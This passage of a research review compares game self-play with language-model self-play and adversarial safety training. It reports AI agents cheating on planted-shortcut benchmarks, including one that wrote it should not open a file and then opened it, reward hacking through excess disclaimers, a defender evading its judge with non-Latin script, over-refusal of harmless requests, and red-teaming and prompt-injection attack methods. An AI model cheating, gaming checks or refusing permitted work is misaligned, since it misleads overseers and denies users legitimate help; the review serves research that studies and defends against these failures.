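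Even a partial failure of the filter can do damage. When it let through 5 per cent of invalid tasks, the solver's agreement with itself began to rise well above its accuracy in training, though its test score barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65 per cent when the filter let through 20 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent when it let through 40 per cent. At that point, the average on a broader set of tests was 32.9 per cent, slightly higher than before training. Anyone watching only that average would have missed the loss of the skill the model was practising, just as someone reading a rating list can miss a game player's worst weakness.

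A strict filter prevented collapse but didn't keep the model improving. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks passed the filter, and progress stopped once the solver had used up those that had passed earlier.

Training the proposer and solver together adds another problem, because the proposer's questions help change the solver's ability and therefore how hard the next questions should be. *DARC* (2026) illustrates this with a simple mathematical model. A solver of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)). The proposer aims for a 50 per cent success rate, so it should set d equal to a. If the solver's ability rises from 0 to 1, the success rate on questions of difficulty 0 rises from 50 to 73 per cent, and the proposer has to find harder ones.

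Not every run has levelled off. *MM-Zero* (2026) applied self-play to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text. The model's average score on visual maths rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent after three rounds, and the solver was still improving after five. Five rounds may be too few to show whether it would level off, since R-Zero's larger model also improved for its first three.

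### What survives from the board games

Self-play still has exact rules wherever a program can decide the result. Running a valid program in Python gives a result as definite as checkmate. R-Zero relies on majority voting, which has no such exact check, so its later decline is unsurprising.

An adversary in Go gains most where its victim always errs, but the proposer in Absolute Zero or R-Zero gets no reward there. Suppose a solver always predicts that Python rounds 2.5 to 3, when Python actually rounds halves to the nearest even number and returns 2. In Absolute Zero, all eight attempts fail, so the proposer gets no reward for the task and the solver has no correct answer to reinforce. In R-Zero, all ten answers agree, so the proposer gets no reward and the filter drops the question. Both systems therefore steer practice toward tasks the solver answers inconsistently and away from those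 it consistently gets wrong.

Giving the proposer no reward when every attempt fails keeps it from succeeding by writing impossible tasks. In Absolute Zero, though, Python has already computed the answer to each output-prediction task, so a correct answer is known to exist even if the solver never finds it. Designers could set aside the tasks the solver always fails and train it on the correct answers. That would help with blind spots the proposer happens to reach, but no opponent would push the proposer toward the others.

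Dice carried backgammon programs into positions they would not have chosen, but a language model's random sampling mostly produces variations on tasks it already tends to write. To add variety, Absolute Zero shows the proposer some earlier tasks and prompts it to write something different. Replacing those examples with a fixed prompt cut the 7B model's average score from 46.8 to 43.8, so this variety contributed more to the score than training the proposer did.

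There is also no complete list of programming tasks or agreed way to weight them, so a model can improve on everything its proposer writes and remain poor at something its users need. In Go, by contrast, the rules define every possible position, and exploitability has a precise meaning even when nobody can calculate it.

### Formal mathematics as the favourable case

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written is true. A solver can't earn reward with a persuasive but faulty argument, so its blind spots are theorems it fails to prove.

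*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) bounds self-play with the goal of solving as many as possible of 3,323 chosen Lean problems. The proposer, solver and guide all start as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. For each unsolved problem, the proposer writes a related but easier one. The guide scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved one. The solver makes eight attempts at every problem, and Lean checks them.

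The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by 1 minus the success rate. The reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. For example, if two of eight attempts succeed and the guide's score is 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 before rescaling.

The guide was there to prevent a failure that Lean can't detect, because Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is worth practising. Without the guide, the proposer eventually wrote long, contrived theorems. More than 80 per cent of them had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original problems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, which gave it more training material but didn't help it with the original problems.

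Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off. The estimated limit was 67.1 per cent of problems solved with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. This 1.6-point difference is small, but it exceeds the 1.1-point variation they found when they tested the curve fitting. The whole method's limit was 7 per cent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems. The method also solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training never solved.

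After generating 6.3 million answers, about 1,900 per original problem, the 7B system had solved more problems than a 671B version of the same prover, which got four attempts at each. This shows how much a long search with training can achieve, but it is weaker evidence of which model is better at proving a new theorem.

The weak point is the translation into Lean. The statement that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n fails in Lean when n is 0, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives and 0 − 1 equals 0. A solver could search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. A mistranslation can also make a theorem too easy. If its assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, and that proof is irrelevant to the intended problem.

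Such errors are common in automatically translated collections. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 problems and used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to identify those that a translation error had made impossible. They removed about a third, leaving 3,323. GPT-5 mini may have missed some, so a few of the problems that no method solved may be false.

### Tests that accept unintended solutions

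Software tests are a weaker check because they try a program on only a few cases. If a test suite for a sorting program contains three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists will pass without sorting anything. When the solver has to write a program from examples, Absolute Zero shows it half of them and tests the program on the rest, so memorising the visible examples isn't enough.

More elaborate checks can have the same gap. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes optimisation problems, such as planning production to maximise profit, and specialised software finds the best value. The model earns credit for code that reaches the same value. Suppose a factory has a limit of 100 machine hours but the best plan uses only 80. A program that omits the limit still earns full credit, but it gives a wrong answer when a larger order would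 need more than 100 hours.

An agent that can use a computer may find ways to cheat instead of solving the task. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating to some degree. Some of the supplied files still contained the project's history, including the official solution, and agents could find other solutions on the web. The developers removed the leaked histories before running their tests, and found no significant cheating when they checked the results afterward.

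*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take such opportunities across ten categories, including maths research, software, biology and creative writing. In a typical task, the instructions make clear that the agent should do its own work, a planted clue leads to a shortcut, and the designers define in advance which action counts as cheating. In one task, the agent enters a contest to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The image's data includes a pointer to a file with the exact coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but reading the file counts as cheating.

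The table gives cheating rates for six of the nine agents. In maths research, the agent had to prove an open conjecture independently, and it cheated by opening an archive that contained a claimed proof. In software engineering, it cheated by looking for the existing fix. The overall figure is the average of all ten categories.

| Agent | Maths research | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
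| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 15% | 78% |

Good behaviour in one category did not reliably predict good behaviour in the others. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks, but it cheated in nearly every maths task. The maths results also show a limit of proof checking. Lean would accept a correct proof that an agent had copied, so the reward would be the same whether the agent had learned to prove theorems or to find other people's proofs.

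Telling agents not to cheat often helped but didn't reliably stop them. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. The software through which an agent works also mattered. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42 per cent of cases with its maker's software and 97 per cent with a general-purpose alternative, excluding one category that doesn't use such software. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. Similarly, a Go program that survives one adversary may still lose to another.

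CheatBench tests finished agents, so it can't show which part of their training led them to cheat. But Phan and colleagues cite cases that implicate training. Anthropic undid one training run after the agents learned, among other things, to collect an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. In a separate experiment, training in deliberately vulnerable environments produced agents that attacked other organisations' systems in simulated tests to get higher rewards. Phan and colleagues don't mention a proposer in either case, but a self-play system with a faulty verifier would reward the same kinds of behaviour, and could also write more tasks where that behaviour succeeds.

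### Single answers and consistent answers

Even when a model doesn't cheat, a high average score can hide unreliable performance. Suppose two models each get 97 per cent of a set of easy questions right on a single try. The first makes its errors at random, so it gets any given question right five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time. The second always fails the same 3 per cent of questions and never fails the others.

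We can distinguish these models by asking each question several times, but not by asking it once. Taking the most common answer would correct most of the first model's slips but none of the second model's errors. Only the second model has something like a blind spot, and testing it on close variants of the questions it fails would show how far the blind spot extends.

Finding such errors in a finished model would not show that self-play caused them. Developers combine many kinds of training, and a model that never set its own tasks could fail in the same way. To test whether self-play is the cause, researchers would have to train two copies of one model with equal compute, one on tasks it wrote itself and the other on tasks written by people, and compare which questions each keeps getting wrong.

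## Language models trained against their own attacks: whether defences generalise

Absolute Zero has no opponent that is rewarded when the solver consistently fails, but safety training can add one. An attacker model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, a defender model answers them, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the result. Several teams have trained the attacker and defender together, hoping the defender will also resist attacks that were not in its training.

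### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built a system called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles under different instructions. A round works as follows:

1. The attacker receives a plain request, which is harmful half the time and harmless the other half.
2. It reasons in private and rewrites the request. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
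3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons in private, then answers or refuses.
4. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
5. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely in each role.

The defender's score has two parts. If each is worth one point, the totals are:

| Prompt | Defender's response | Harm | Refusal | Total |
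|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Replies without refusing or doing harm | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total, plus a reward for keeping the request's original intent, whether harmful or harmless. On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refused everything would average 1 point, while a perfect one would average 2.

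Liu and colleagues then tested their models with three automated attack methods not used in training. Against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly revises a prompt, fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent. AutoDAN, which uses an optimisation procedure, fell from 17.0 to 10.5 per cent. X-Teaming, which plans whole conversations, fell only from 76 to 66 per cent. The defence carried over to all three attacks, but proportionally least to the conversational one, and Self-RedTeam's training had used only single prompts.

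### The equilibrium argument

Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. In the proof, a harmful answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and other safe answers score between 0 and 1.

1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt always draws a harmful answer.
2. An attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender would score −1 every time. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender already averages −1.
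3. A defender that refused everything would average at least 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender could therefore gain by changing its policy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful answer, scored −1, 40 per cent of the time and a perfect answer, scored +1, the rest of the time. The defender averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on that prompt. If another prompt holds the defender to 0, the attacker scores better by sending that one instead, so the weakness can survive at equilibrium.

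*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. It uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best available reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. A safe refusal is always available, so a harmful reply can never be best. But this assumes most of the conclusion, because the defender trains only on prompts the attacker does send.

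Both versions require an attacker that can find any remaining weakness and a judge that never makes a mistake. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee training will reach an equilibrium. In practice neither requirement is met, and the attacker's failures are easier to measure than the judge's.

### Attackers that settle on a few styles

When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic, one of 35 on a standard list. When both sides learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of attacks.

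However, a learning defender may only delay the narrowing of attacks. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained attackers and defenders together in three runs and measured how much the attacks on each request differed in meaning. After 24 attacker updates, this variety had fallen to 61 to 63 per cent of its starting level, while the attacks' success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

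A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), suggests that the reward is the main cause. The attacker writes 16 attacks on each request and is rewarded only for success. If four succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a training weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. A success in a new style gets no more weight than one in a familiar style. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so training kept reinforcing the styles that had already worked. After 12 updates, variety was down to 50 per cent with a frozen defender and 89 per cent with a learning one, though Tava ran each version only once.

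If all 16 attacks fail, each gets a weight of zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. Training can therefore miss a weakness that no attack has yet exposed, as it could with a chess adversary that never won a game.

An attacker that uses only a few strategies can leave the defender weak against others. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that their attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request. Their best defender cut the attack success rate from 18.8 to 4.7 per cent on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On DAN, a collection of attack prompts that people had used in the wild, 24.0 per cent of attacks still succeeded, down from 39.3 per cent. They suspect that the narrow range of training attacks explains the weaker defence on DAN. They also tried two ways of keeping the attacker's word choice varied, but neither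 restored real variety in strategy.

Training against many defenders has worked better. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as an email or web page to take control of an AI agent that reads it. In early runs with one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but with many defenders it learned to probe each one for its particular weaknesses.

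OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked this model in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4 per cent of attempts succeeded. OpenAI had also held out some groups of attacks and tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89 per cent in the best one. These results are encouraging, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, KataGo's first defence also stopped the adversary it was meant to stop, but then lost to a retrained one. The equivalent test here would be to train a new attacker against a frozen copy of GPT-5.6.

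### Judges that reward the wrong thing

A judge of harmful answers can be wrong, unlike the rules of Go, which settle who won. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that zero-sum scoring makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker wins if it can make the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their system, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. This game isn't zero-sum, so the equilibrium proof above doesn't apply. By contrast, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues that zero-sum scoring keeps training stable.

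The strength of the defence also depends on how the judge scores answers. AdvGame's judge normally picks the better of two answers. When it scored answers one at a time, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.7 to 14.1 per cent on HarmBench, and from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent on another test set, WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues think separate scores are easier for the models to exploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to block a cruder trick. Their defender could evade the judge by answering an English request largely in a non-Latin script, so they withheld its reward when it did this.

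Mistakes like these don't explain all the improvement. Liu and colleagues trained one defender with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and kept WildGuard for testing. The share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded fell from 86.4 to 44.1 per cent, a slightly larger drop than when WildGuard was used for both training and testing. The defender had evidently learned more than the quirks of one judge, although this test can't detect errors that both judges share.

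### Refusing harmless requests

If only attacks are measured, a defender can also look safe by refusing too much. Wen and colleagues trained one defender on plain harmful requests, without an attacker. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against it 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent for their full system. But it answered only 49.6 per cent of harmless requests written to look suspicious, while the full system answered 96.8 per cent.

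Latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go, can have an even stronger effect. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a version of it stopped nearly all harmful answers from a Llama model. It also cut the model's answer rate on harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer, from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

The systems are hard to compare because the teams used different tests. The table shows how often PAIR succeeded against three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

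| Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Testers' own newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | – |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |

All three teams found that Self-RedTeam helped, by between 8 and 13 percentage points. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender answers about 95 per cent of harmless questions, compared with about 82 per cent for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. However, they took the other systems' figures from Paulus and colleagues, on whose test even the original model scored only 82.4 per cent. The apparent advantage may come entirely from the difference in tests.

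It's also unclear how much of the benefit requires an attacker that learns. AdvGame reduced successful attacks on HarmBench from 31.6 to 4.7 per cent, and to 5.1 per cent with an attacker that had learned only to format its prompts correctly. A learning attacker made more difference on WildJailbreak, where it reduced successful attacks from 16.6 to 8.5 per cent.

### Repeated attack and repair of software

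Software offers a more exact test because a program can check whether an exploit works. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents take turns attacking and repairing five programs with security flaws that had no public fixes. The repeated contests used GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did not change, so the agents could learn only from what happened during a session.

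The main result covers 117 rounds in which the defender first changed the source code and the attacker could read the changes before trying again. To win, the defender needed a program that still built, still worked and resisted attack. The attacker won 115 rounds and the defender won two, both on the same program. The attacker may have won some rounds because a repair broke the program, and the team reviewed only five rounds in detail.

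The rounds within a session are not independent, because both agents keep information from earlier rounds and changes to the software carry over. The full experiment had 576 rounds in 84 sessions, or about seven per session. If a defender overlooks one hole for a whole session, the attacker can win every round through it, and a single failure is counted about seven times. Treating the 117 rounds as separate trials would greatly overstate how certain the result is.

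After the defender had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test periods, or 18 per cent. This figure is a better guide to whether repairs carry over to other attacks, though some of the periods covered unfinished repairs and the periods are not independent. Attackers do not always have the advantage. On a separate set of 209 publicly known flaws, one system repaired 175 and exploited 161, though a repair there only had to stop the known exploit.

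### How far the comparison with Go goes

Language allows far more possible attacks than Go. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^1,500 sequences of 300 tokens, the longest attack Tava allowed. Go has about 10^170 possible board positions. Most of those token sequences are gibberish, so the number of distinct weaknesses matters more, but nobody knows that number for Go or for language. The rings in Go alone come in thousands of variations, and a language model has to handle every subject people write about.

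Finding new attacks on small language models also takes much less compute than training the original KataGo adversary, which took more than 2,000 GPU-days. A Self-RedTeam run, which trains both attacker and defender, took two to four hours on four GPUs, and PAIR needs no training. GPT-Red's much larger compute budget suggests that strong production models are harder to attack, but OpenAI wanted a general-purpose attacker, and finding one successful prompt may take far less compute.

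Defences seem to generalise to new attacks better in language models than in Go, although the language models faced easier tests. AdvGame reduced PAIR's success rate from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent without training on PAIR's attacks. After nine rounds of defence, the Go program KataGo still lost most of its games to a new adversary at lower levels of search. But that adversary had trained extensively against that version of KataGo, whereas PAIR only revises individual prompts.

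The analogy with Go is limited in other ways too. A language model can refuse a suspicious request, while a Go program has to move or pass. A company that hosts its model can also watch for attacks, block accounts, add filters and retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues note that their tests left out such system-level protections and therefore overstate what a real attacker would achieve. OpenAI has also used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2.

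These protections are much weaker for models that anyone can download. As with KataGo, an attacker can practise on a private copy, and the developer can't update copies already downloaded. Even with a hosted model, the company has to notice an attack before it can respond, and it can't take back a harmful answer already given.
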